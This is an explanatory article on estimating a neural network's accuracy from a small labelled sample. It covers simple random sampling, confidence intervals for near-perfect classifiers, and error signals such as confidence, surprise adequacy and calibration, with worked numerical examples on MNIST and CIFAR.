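# Estimating a neural network's accuracy from few labelled test inputs: adaptive sampling and simple random sampling

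## What is being estimated and what makes an estimate good

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly. Many classifiers are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose numerical settings a computer has adjusted using examples with known answers. Measuring a finished network's accuracy takes further examples with known answers, and often a person has to supply each of those answers by hand. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate accuracy from a few hundred answers instead of the many thousands a full count would need. Software engineers call this work operational testing. In machine learning it is usually called active testing, a name Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Active Testing* for methods that pick the inputs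 deliberately.

### A fixed network, a pool and a budget

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, stated the problem for deep neural networks (DNNs) in a form that later papers have kept. A tester has a trained network, which stays fixed, and a test pool of N unlabelled inputs collected from the place where the network will be used. The tester can obtain the true class, or label, of only n of these inputs, where n is far smaller than N. The task is to choose which n inputs to label and use their labels to estimate the network's accuracy on all N with as little error as possible.

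Li and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to adopt a foreign supplier's network for telling malignant from benign MRI images. The hospital can collect plenty of images by scanning patients and volunteers, but finding out what an image shows takes an expert, laboratory tests and sometimes a biopsy. In *Pathology Foundation Models*, Ochi, Komura and Ishikawa (2024) estimate the cost of the expert alone for microscope slides of tissue. At $149 an hour and five minutes a slide, a label costs about $12, so labelling 10,000 slides costs about $124,000 and takes more than 800 hours of a pathologist's time, while labelling 300 costs under $4,000. Finer labels take far longer. *An Iterative, Pathologist-in-the-Loop Workflow for Generation of Clinical-Grade Synthetic Pathology Images* gives an estimate of over 7,100 hours for labelling every small tile of one collection of slides,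 against about 20 hours for rough outlines on the whole slides.

Running the network takes little effort compared with labelling inputs. Before obtaining any labels, the tester has the network's predicted class for every input in the pool, and usually its confidence, which is the probability it assigns to that class.

For input i, let eᵢ be 1 if the predicted class differs from the true label (an error) and 0 if the two agree. The accuracy on the pool is then

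θ = 1 − (1/N) Σ eᵢ

with the sum running over all N inputs. A network that errs on 300 inputs out of 10,000 has θ = 0.97. Many papers work with a general "loss", a number for how bad each prediction is, and call its average the "risk". The 0-or-1 error is one such loss, so their results about risk cover accuracy as well. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, treat the inputs and their labels as fixed quantities, and this convention matters for everything below. It leaves the choice of inputs to label as the main source of chance, and that choice is in the tester's hands.

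### The pool and the inputs still to come

The hospital cares more about next year's patients than about the images it has collected. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the average loss over all the inputs the network might receive from the average loss over the N inputs in the pool, and estimates the second. If the pool is a random sample of future inputs, little is lost by estimating the second instead of the first. A plain average over randomly chosen pool inputs is then an unbiased estimate of both, as *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) points out. With a pool of 10,000 inputs, pool accuracy and future accuracy should differ by chance by no more than about one percentage point.

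It is harder to know whether the pool resembles future use. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports results on a second test set for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The new set has 2,000 pictures, taken from the same source as the originals and labelled under the same instructions. Every network tested did worse on it. The best network's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and that of a common design called ResNet fell from 93.5% to 85.2%. Sampling error on a set of that size is about one point, which is too small to explain the drop. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, which suggests that researchers had not tuned their networks to the old test images. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new pictures were slightly harder. Despite the careful attempt to make the two sets alike, a perfect estimate of that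 ResNet's accuracy on the old pool would have been about eight points too high for the new one.

Hospitals differ from one another far more than that. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten large networks that turn tissue images into numerical descriptions for other classifiers to use. For three of these networks, a simple classifier could identify from the descriptions which of five medical centres had supplied an image, with about 99% accuracy. When a classifier built on the descriptions mistook one cancer for another, the similar images that misled it came disproportionately from the same centre as the misclassified image. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later comparison of 20 such networks, by Kömen and colleagues, in which none was fully robust and corrections for staining and batch differences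 did not remove the drops in performance between centres. Accuracy measured on one hospital's slides may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy at another hospital.

No sampling method can correct for a pool that does not resemble real use. Labelling all N inputs gives θ exactly, and no way of choosing among them can do better. If a kind of image is missing from the pool, no scheme can select it. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, warn that a representative sample will overstate accuracy if conditions drift after the test. This is correct, and it applies equally to DeepEST, the error-seeking method they propose in the same paper, because DeepEST also estimates accuracy on the original pool. Correcting for drift requires a fresh pool or outside knowledge of how the mix of inputs has changed.

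### Bias, variance and mean squared error

An estimator is a rule that turns the labelled inputs into a number, θ̂, meant to lie near θ. If the rule involves random choices, a second run would pick other inputs and give another number. Judging the rule means asking how it would do over many runs:

- Its bias is the average of θ̂ over those runs, minus θ.
- Its variance is the average squared distance of θ̂ from its own average.
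- Its mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance of θ̂ from θ.

MSE = variance + bias². If m is the average of θ̂ over runs, the error splits into two parts, θ̂ − θ = (θ̂ − m) + (m − θ). Squaring both sides and averaging over runs gives the variance, which is the average of (θ̂ − m)², plus the squared bias, (m − θ)². The cross term drops out because θ̂ − m averages to zero.

A pool of four inputs shows how a sensible-looking rule can fail. The network gets one of the four wrong, so its accuracy is θ = 0.75.

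| Input | Confidence | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0 |

Suppose a tester can label only two inputs and chooses the two least confident, 1 and 2, expecting errors there. The tester finds one error and reports an accuracy of 0.5. Repeating the procedure gives 0.5 again because the selection rule is not random. The variance is therefore zero, the bias is −0.25 and the MSE is 0.0625.

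A tester who picks two of the four inputs at random can draw six pairs. The three pairs that contain input 1 give an estimate of 0.5, and the other three give 1.0. The estimates average to the true accuracy of 0.75, so the bias is zero. Each estimate is off by 0.25, so the variance is 0.0625. The two rules have the same MSE, but random selection is too high as often as it is too low, while the other rule is wrong in the same direction every time.

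The two methods no longer tie when the pool is larger. With a thousand copies of each input and 2,000 labels, the least-confident rule still gives an estimate of 0.5, but the random estimate now typically differs from 0.75 by only 0.7 of a percentage point, and its MSE has fallen to about 0.00005. With a more realistic 400 labels, the least-confident rule selects only copies of input 1, and its estimate falls to zero.

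The direction of the bias depends on which inputs the network gets wrong. If the network had been wrong about input 4 and right about input 1, the estimated accuracy would have been 100%. In practice, networks tend to make more errors on inputs where their confidence is low, so the rule usually underestimates accuracy. Kossen and colleagues favoured uncertain inputs from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, took a plain average of the losses, and clearly overestimated the network's loss. Favouring uncertain inputs does not bias the estimate if the estimator weights each label to undo the uneven selection. But this correction requires every input to have some chance of being picked, and the least-confident rule never picks inputs 3 and 4.

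Guerriero and colleagues want an estimate to be unbiased and to have low variance for the number of labels used. These are good defaults, though a slightly biased estimator can have a lower mean squared error when labels are very scarce. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues discuss one such case, where another model's predictions replace the missing labels. The resulting estimate can be accurate if that model is already very good and there are very few labels. With more labels, the variance of competing methods falls and the bias becomes harder to justify.

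A method's relative efficiency is the MSE of simple random sampling, in which every pool input is equally likely to be labelled, divided by the method's own MSE at the same budget. A value above 1 means the method is better than simple random sampling. Liu and colleagues report the inverse of this ratio. Their best reduction in MSE at 70 labels, 28%, corresponds to a relative efficiency of about 1.39 (1/0.72).

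### Three problems that look the same

Active learning also selects inputs to label, but uses them to train a better network. Kossen and colleagues explain that many of its selection rules are unsuitable for testing because they avoid inputs that are ambiguous in themselves. More data will not resolve those ambiguities, but a network errs on such inputs and a test has to count them. Bias is also less of a problem in training, where it can partly cancel a bias already in the training loss. Error finding, the aim of much software testing, looks for as many mistakes as possible so that engineers can fix them. Those mistakes cannot be used to estimate accuracy unless we know how likely the search was to find each one. Label-free estimation uses no new labels. *Aries*, for example, assumes that a network is about equally accurate on inputs that lie equally far from its decision boundary, the border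 at which its prediction changes. It applies accuracies measured on an old labelled test set to new data, and on altered versions of two image collections its estimates differed from the true accuracy by between 0.03% and 2.60%. In 96 of 128 comparisons, it also beat methods that label a selected sample. But label-free estimation cannot detect when its assumption has failed. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023), in *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, swapped the labels of the digits 2 and 7 in the data a network met after release. True accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.70, but the estimate from SelfChecker, a different label-free method, stayed at about 0.87. An estimate from 500 labelled inputs was 0.713.

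### Three test sets with every label known

Most experiments on these methods use one or more of three image collections. *THE MNIST DATABASE*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides 60,000 training and 10,000 test greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. The first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000 because US Census Bureau employees wrote the first half and high-school students wrote the second.

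CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky created with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. It has ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 1,000 test images in each.

CIFAR-100 has the same size and format as CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, each with 500 training and 100 test images. Many of the classes are closely related, such as maple, oak and willow, and networks make many more errors on it.

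All three datasets are small and old, and a high score on them is no longer impressive, but they are useful here because every label is known. An experimenter can hide the labels, reveal n of them to an estimator, and compare the result with the accuracy on the full set. Repeating this many times gives the bias, the variance and the MSE. Liu and colleagues ran 3,000 repetitions for each setting in their work on language models. The hospital gets one run and never sees the true value, so it has to rely on what such experiments have shown about its chosen method. In MNIST, the first half of the test file is easier than the second, so labelling the first 500 images in file order samples only the easier half.

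Known labels can be wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious test labels and showed each one to five people. This check confirmed 15 wrong labels in MNIST, 54 in CIFAR-10 and 585 in CIFAR-100, each out of 10,000. The labels that the algorithm did not flag went unchecked, so the real numbers may be higher. These errors hardly affect a comparison of estimators, because the estimate and the value being estimated both use the same recorded labels. However, nearly 6% of the CIFAR-100 test labels are wrong, which matters a good deal to anyone who reads a score on it as the share of pictures that a network gets right.

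## Begin with a simple random sample

Most testers choose the inputs to label at random. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues describe this as the usual practice in computer vision and suggest two reasons why it persists. Practitioners lack guidance on which alternative they can trust without tuning, and nobody had compared the alternatives thoroughly on image data. Random sampling also has advantages, since its accuracy estimate is unbiased for any network and a short formula gives the estimate's precision.

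### Drawing the sample

The tester numbers the N inputs, has a computer shuffle the numbers, and labels the first n inputs on the shuffled list. Every possible set of n inputs is then equally likely to be the one labelled, which is how the lecture notes *Simple Random Sampling* (2025) define the method. If the network errs on k of the labelled inputs, the estimated accuracy is

θ̂ = 1 − k/n

The tester has to label every input drawn, even an image that an expert finds hard to read. The network is probably more likely to misclassify such an image, so swapping it for a clearer one would bias the accuracy estimate upward.

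The observed error rate k/n is an unbiased estimate because every input i has the same chance, n/N, of being in the sample. An input adds eᵢ/n to k/n if it is sampled and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution over repeated samples is (n/N) × (eᵢ/n) = eᵢ/N. Summing over all N inputs gives (1/N) Σ eᵢ, the true error rate of the pool. This holds whichever inputs the network gets wrong, even if its confidence is unrelated to its errors.

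Since the sample is chosen without using the network, the same labels also give an unbiased estimate for a second network, as long as nobody has used them to train or select it. The tester can give annotators the whole list of inputs before any labelling begins. Fogliato and colleagues point out that annotation is typically contracted out and done all at once, which makes it awkward to use methods where each input is chosen only after the previous one is labelled.

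### How far off the estimate will be

Suppose first that the tester draws with replacement, so that the same input can come up twice. Each draw is then independent of the others, and the network is right on it with probability θ. A quantity that equals 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise has variance θ(1−θ). Averaging n independent draws divides this by n:

Var(θ̂) = θ(1−θ)/n

In practice nobody labels the same input twice. Drawing without replacement makes the variance a little smaller, because each error drawn leaves one fewer in the pool and the draws partly balance each other. Write σ² for θ(1−θ) and c for the covariance between any two draws. If the tester drew all N inputs, the total number of errors would be the same every time, so its variance would be zero:

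Nσ² + N(N−1)c = 0, which gives c = −σ²/(N−1)

For a sample of n, the variance of the average is (nσ² + n(n−1)c)/n². Substituting c gives the result in UBC's *Sampling from Finite Populations*:

Var(θ̂) = θ(1−θ)/n × (N−n)/(N−1)

For the pool of four inputs with θ = 0.75 and two labels, this is 0.1875/2 × 2/3 = 0.0625, the same variance found by listing all six pairs.

The last factor is the finite population correction. It is close to 1 when the pool is much larger than the sample, and a Runestone Academy textbook omits it when N is more than 20 times n. The estimate's precision therefore depends on the number of labels and hardly at all on the fraction of the pool they make up. With 200 labels, the estimate is almost as precise for a pool of a million inputs as for a pool of 10,000.

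The square root of the variance is the standard error, which is roughly how far a typical estimate lies from the truth. Two of the networks that Guerriero and colleagues used to test DeepEST show how much the standard error depends on the network's accuracy. Each has a pool of 10,000 test inputs, and the figures below are for 200 labels.

| | CIFAR-100 network | MNIST network |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70.48% | 99.05% |
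| θ(1−θ) | 0.2081 | 0.0094 |
| Standard error | 3.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Expected errors in the sample | 59.0 | 1.9 |
| Standard error as a share of the error rate | 11% | 72% |

The finite population correction would lower these standard errors by only 1%. The formula fits Guerriero and colleagues' random samples well. Over 30 samples of 200 inputs, the number of errors had a standard deviation of 6.53 for the CIFAR-100 network (predicted 6.45) and 1.52 for the MNIST network (predicted 1.37).

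They also remark that random sampling tended to overestimate the accuracy of both networks. For the CIFAR-100 network, this looks like chance. Its 30 samples of 200 contained an average of 57.33 errors instead of the expected 59.04, a gap of only about one and a half standard errors for an average of 30 runs. The explanation is different for the MNIST network because its estimates are skewed.

### How many labels a given margin takes

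If estimates scatter around the truth in a bell curve, 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of it. Testers call this distance the 95% margin. To get a margin of E, ignoring the finite population correction, the tester needs

n = 1.96² θ(1−θ)/E²

For the CIFAR-100 network and a margin of one percentage point, that is 3.84 × 0.2081/0.0001, or about 8,000 labels. Maharaj (2025), in *Sample Size Determination*, also gives the version for a finite pool, which for accuracy becomes

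n = N × 1.96² θ(1−θ) / [(N−1)E² + 1.96² θ(1−θ)]

With N = 10,000, the number of labels needed to estimate accuracy on the pool drops to about 4,400. Estimating accuracy on future inputs to the same margin still takes about 8,000 labels, even if the pool is a random sample of those inputs.

The hospital in the earlier example can't afford either number of labels. At about $12 for each pathologist's label, 4,400 slides would cost over $50,000. A wider margin requires far fewer labels, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. A margin of five points requires only about 310.

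The formulas contain θ, which the tester does not know. Maharaj suggests taking a preliminary value from historical data or a small first sample. Without either, the safe choice is θ = 0.5, because θ(1−θ) is largest there. A margin of error of one percentage point on 10,000 inputs then requires about 4,900 labels.

For the MNIST network, the same formula gives only about 350 labels, but a one-point margin is of little use when the error rate itself is 0.95%. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) argues for setting the margin relative to the size of the proportion. A relative margin requires more labels when the error rate is lower. To estimate the error rate to within a fifth of its value, the tester needs about 220 labels for the CIFAR-100 network and about 5,000, half the pool, for the MNIST network.

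All these numbers depend on the tester drawing inputs one at a time. The hospital may find it easier to draw 20 patients and label ten images from each, but a network that misreads one image from a patient is more likely to misread the others. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) uses a standard correction for such groups. The variance grows by a factor of about 1 + ρ(B−1), where B is the number of inputs per group and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. With B = 10 and ρ = 0.1 the factor is 1.9, so the 200 labels give about as much information as 105 independent ones. If the target is pool accuracy, drawing 200 images separately from the whole pool avoids this loss, however many images each patient supplied.

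### When the sample contains no errors

With 50 labels, the chance that the MNIST network makes no error in the sample is 0.9905⁵⁰, or 62%, and the estimated accuracy is then 100%. In another 30% of samples there is one error and the estimate is 98%, and in the remaining 8% it is 96% or lower. The estimates average to the true accuracy of 99.05%, but most are slightly too high, a few are much too low, and none can fall between 98% and 100%.

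Guerriero and colleagues found no errors in 18 of 30 random samples at a low budget. At their smallest budget, 50 labels, 19 of 30 samples would be expected to contain no errors. Such error-free samples would explain why they mostly overestimated this network's accuracy even though the estimator is unbiased. With 200 labels, about 15% of samples still contain no errors.

A sample without errors does put a limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is p, then n labels turn up no errors with probability (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with what the tester saw. Taking logarithms, n × ln(1−p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so

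p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, took it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and applied it to reports of keyhole surgery in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood-vessel injury. Depending on the number of patients, the reports were still compatible with risks from 0.4% to 12%. The approximation is good even for small samples. At n = 20 it gives 15%, and the exact value is 14%.

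After 50 labels with no errors, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the network's error rate is at most 6%. After 200, the limit is 1.5%. Showing that accuracy is at least 99% takes 300 random inputs without an error. The MNIST network is more than 99% accurate, but it would pass this test only about 6% of the time.

### Normal, Wilson and exact intervals

When a sample contains errors, as most do, the tester needs a range with a lower and an upper limit. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the sample by a method whose ranges should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The method's coverage is the share of samples in which the range actually contains that value.

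The textbook method is the normal interval, also known as the Wald interval:

θ̂ ± 1.96 √(θ̂(1−θ̂)/n)

The normal interval uses the estimate θ̂ in place of the true θ in the formula for the standard error. If the sample contains no errors, θ̂ is 1 and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 100-question tests for models with accuracies anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the normal interval had an average coverage of 92.5%. Many of those accuracies were middling, and the method works fairly well for them. For the MNIST network, the interval's coverage, calculated from the binomial distribution, is 85% with 200 labels and only 38% with 50.

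Adding labels does not improve coverage steadily either. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that for an error rate of 0.5% the coverage is 94.5% with 591 observations and 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one error, about 15% of all samples, because their interval for the error rate just reaches 0.5% with 591 observations but falls just short with 592.

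Resampling does not solve the problem. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the labelled inputs and measures how much the estimate varies among them, but if the original sample has no errors, neither do the resamples. Bowyer and colleagues found that the bootstrap's coverage was also too low.

The Wilson interval avoids the collapse by keeping θ in the standard error. It contains every value of θ for which the estimate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that θ:

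|θ̂ − θ| ≤ 1.96 √(θ(1−θ)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval. With z = 1.96 they are

[θ̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(θ̂(1−θ̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The centre of this interval lies slightly closer to 50% than θ̂ does, as if the tester had seen about two more correct answers and two more errors.

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end is the accuracy at which the probability of getting the observed number of errors or fewer is 2.5%. Its upper end is the accuracy at which the probability of getting that number or more is 2.5%. When there are no errors, the upper end is 100%.

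| Sample | Normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 labels, no errors | 100% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% |
| 200 labels, 2 errors | 97.6% to 100.4% | 96.4% to 99.7% | 96.4% to 99.9% |
| 200 labels, 59 errors | 64.2% to 76.8% | 63.8% to 76.4% | 63.7% to 76.7% |

The choice of interval hardly matters for the CIFAR-100 network in the last row. In the middle row, the normal interval runs past 100% and, more seriously, its lower limit is more than a percentage point too high. The lower limit in the first row is 92.9%, rather than the 94% given by the rule of three, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side. The University of York guidance on zero events uses this stricter limit, which corresponds to an error rate of about 3.7/n.

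The exact interval always has at least its stated coverage, but it usually has more, which makes it wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative". For the MNIST network, it covers the true accuracy about 99% of the time with either 50 or 200 labels. The Wilson interval covers it 92% of the time with 50 labels and 96% with 200. Its coverage can be lower at extremely high accuracy. Brown and colleagues found that it falls to about 84% when the error rate is about 0.18/n, which is 99.9% accuracy with 200 labels.

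Anglin compared these methods on samples of 10 to 250 with true values up to 95%, and found the Wilson, exact and Agresti–Coull intervals all reasonable. The Agresti–Coull interval adds two correct answers and two errors to the sample and then applies the normal formula. Anglin prefers it for its simplicity, as do Brown and colleagues for samples above 40, while Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or a Bayesian interval. With a few hundred labels, these intervals perform similarly. Wilson is a sensible default, and the exact interval is worth its extra width when the network is extremely accurate and an overconfident result would be harmful.

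The better intervals also require somewhat more labels than the simple sample-size formula gives. For a network with 95% accuracy and a five-point margin of error, the formula gives 73 labels, while Anglin's table for the Agresti–Coull interval gives 93. None of these intervals is valid if some inputs are more likely to be selected than others.

### The example pool

We can compare random sampling with other methods on an invented pool of 10,000 inputs, of which 9,000 are easy and 1,000 are hard. The network gets 1% of the easy inputs and 30% of the hard ones wrong. That makes 90 + 300 = 390 errors, so its accuracy on the pool is 1 − 390/10,000 = 96.1%.

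The variance per label is 0.961 × 0.039 = 0.0375. With 200 labels, the variance of the estimate is 0.0375/200, so the standard error is 1.37 percentage points. Reducing the 95% margin of error to one point would take about 1,260 labels, after correcting for the finite pool.

A random sample of 200 inputs contains about 8 errors on average. If it contains exactly 8, the estimated accuracy is 96% and the Wilson interval runs from 92.3% to 98.0%. About 180 of the labels go to easy inputs, which account for fewer than two of the errors, while the other 20 or so go to hard inputs, which account for six. The number of hard inputs also varies by chance. One sample may include 12 and another 28, and the estimated accuracy will tend to be too high with 12 and too low with 28.

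## Find a signal that predicts errors

If a tester knew which 1,000 inputs in the example pool were hard, they could decide in advance how many of those to label instead of leaving the number to chance. Every method that improves on simple random sampling needs similar information about each input before labelling it. Without this information, the tester has no reason to prefer one input to another.

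In practice, the tester has no list of the hard inputs in a pool, but can compute several numbers for every input that tend to be higher where the network errs. The tester can use such an error signal to decide which inputs to label and how much weight to give each label. The signal does not have to be right about every input. Computing it requires some access to the network, and how much depends on the signal.

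### Confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces a score zₖ, called a logit, for each class k. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the confidence. The error signal is 1 minus the confidence.

Confidence takes no extra work to obtain and requires only the network's output, so the hospital could use it even if the foreign supplier kept the network's inner workings secret.

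Other formulas use all the probabilities instead of only the largest. Entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, and DeepGini, 1 − Σ pₖ², are both high when the probability is spread over many classes. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, compared these formulas on four classification tasks, training 100 networks for each. They found no statistically significant difference in how early the formulas ranked the errors, so a tester loses little by using plain confidence.

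### Surprise

In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) proposed looking inside the network instead. They expected more errors on inputs unlike the training data, and used the network's internal response to measure how different an input is. When the network processes an input, each neuron produces a number called its activation. The activations of a chosen set of neurons, usually one layer, form a list called the activation trace. The tester records a trace for every training input and every pool input, then compares the pool traces with the training traces in one of two ways.

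Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) is a ratio of two distances. The tester finds the training trace nearest to the new input's trace among training inputs that the network assigns to the same class. The distance between the two is a. Starting from that training trace, the tester then finds the nearest training trace that the network assigns to any other class, at distance b. The surprise is

DSA = a / b

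If a = 2 and b = 8, DSA is 0.25, and the new input is well inside its class. If a = 7 and b = 8, DSA is 0.875, and the new input is almost as far from the nearest input in its class as that input is from another class.

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) measures how crowded the neighbourhood of the new trace is. The tester places a small bell-shaped bump K on each of the M training traces and averages the heights of all the bumps at the new trace. With α(x) for the trace of input x, this gives an estimated density

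f̂(x) = (1/M) Σ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ))

and LSA = −log f̂(x). A trace in an empty region has a low density and therefore a high surprise. For classifiers, Kim and colleagues included only the training inputs that the network assigns to the same class as x.

The choice of layer can matter. When Kim and colleagues used surprise to detect CIFAR-10 images altered to fool the network, DSA worked best on one of the two deepest layers for four of the five kinds of alteration. LSA showed no clear pattern across layers.

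Both measures require the activations of a hidden layer and the original training inputs, though not the training labels. A supplier may refuse to share either. The measures also need more computation. Comparing every MNIST test image with every training image takes 600 million distance calculations. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) presents a faster implementation that cuts the running time by up to 97%. A few minutes of computing costs little for a hospital that pays $12 a label, so access is the main obstacle.

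### Disagreement

When two models predict different classes for the same input, at least one of them is wrong. If a second model is about as accurate as the tested network or better, the inputs they disagree on will include many of the tested network's errors. With several other models (an ensemble), the signal is the share of them that disagree with the tested network.

The tester needs only the tested network's predictions but has to find or train the other models. One ready-made option is a foundation model, a large network trained on very broad data. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) uses one as a reference for judging a specialised classifier on unlabelled inputs. The tester can also train a second model on the test labels as they come in.

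Disagreement can also come from repeated runs of a single network. Many networks are trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step. If the tester leaves dropout on after training, repeated runs on the same input can give different classes. The signal is the share of runs that differ from the most common class. Weiss and Tonella used 200 runs per input. The tester can also run the network on slightly altered copies of each image, as *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) does with X-rays.

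All these versions miss errors on which the models agree. Models trained on the same images are likely to share many of their errors.

### Calibration

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level. For example, 90% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.9 should be correct. If a network were perfectly calibrated on the pool, its average confidence would be a good estimate of its accuracy, and the tester would hardly need labels. But the tester needs labels to find out whether the network is calibrated.

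An overconfident network is right less often than its confidence implies. Gogulapati (*ShiftGuard*, 2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ran it on 1,000 held-out images. The network's average confidence was 98.1%, which implies about 19 errors, but it made 76. Because 1 minus the confidence added up to 19 over all the images, its average over the errors was at most 19/76, or 0.25. The network was therefore at least 75% confident, on average, when it was wrong.

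An overconfident network makes errors on inputs that a tester guided by confidence seldom labels. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.999 on a large group of inputs and gets 1% of them wrong. Its confidence implies one error per thousand inputs, but there are ten. A method that selects inputs in proportion to this implied error rate will label very few inputs from the group.

The usual repair is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

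pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With two classes whose logits differ by 4, the confidence is 98.2% at T = 1 and 88.1% at T = 2. A tester who sees only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1.

The tester fits T on labelled inputs that were not used in training, choosing the value that makes their true classes most probable. Using a labelled validation set supplied with the network requires no new labelling, but the set has to resemble the pool. *Bridging Domain Expertise* reports that networks typically become more overconfident when inputs differ from the training data. A temperature fitted on the supplier's images may therefore be too low for the hospital's. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) notes that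 for a long time most research tested calibration methods only on data like the training data.

The set also has to be large enough. *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) fitted temperatures for classifiers of cervical cells on five splits of the data. For one network design, the fitted temperature ranged from 0.25 to 0.53, partly because few images were available for the fit, according to the paper.

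*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) raises a different objection, that a single true class per image misrepresents images on which people disagree. It uses CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. The objection is fair if confidence is meant to reflect human doubt, but estimating accuracy against one recorded label per input requires confidence to match that label.

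Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, so it doesn't affect accuracy. With two classes it also keeps the inputs in the same order of confidence, though with more classes the order may shift somewhat. It therefore corrects the confidence values but does little to separate confident errors from correct predictions with similar confidence.

A tester cannot assume that a network is overconfident. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reports that Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the accurate networks of the time were overconfident, and that Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that vision transformers, a newer design, were better calibrated. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that two networks that classify brain MRI scans, a vision transformer and a ResNet-50, were underconfident. A temperature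 of about 0.62 cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 6.6 to 2.0 percentage points for the vision transformer and from 7.2 to 1.6 for the ResNet-50. The cervical-cell classifiers were also underconfident, but Gogulapati's ResNet-18, also from 2026, was overconfident.

### How well the signals separate errors

A signal can rank inputs well even if its values are badly calibrated. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen misclassified input than for a randomly chosen correctly classified one, with ties counting as half. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. In the example pool, knowing which inputs are hard gives an AUROC of about 0.85.

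Weiss and Tonella ranked test inputs by each signal and reported how early the errors appeared in the list. Combining their scores with the networks' accuracies gives these approximate AUROCs:

| Signal | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Time on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 second |
| DSA | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 1,060 seconds |
| LSA | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 152 seconds |
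| Disagreement under dropout | 0.98 | 0.87 | not tested | 221 seconds |

Confidence was the best signal on all three collections and took the least computation. LSA was no better than chance on CIFAR-10. When Weiss and Tonella added corrupted images to MNIST, disagreement scored higher than confidence, at about 0.93 against 0.91. DSA fell to about 0.71, even though it is meant to detect unfamiliar images.

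In the 2021 DeepEST study, Guerriero and colleagues fitted logistic curves, which are S-shaped and give the probability of an error at each value of a signal. A steep curve means that the signal separates errors from correct predictions sharply. For the MNIST network, errors were very rare at any confidence above 0.7, and their probability rose abruptly once DSA passed about 0.9 or LSA passed about 300. The signals separated errors from correct predictions much less sharply for CIFAR-10, and the DSA curve was nearly flat. On CIFAR-100, errors were common even at high confidence.

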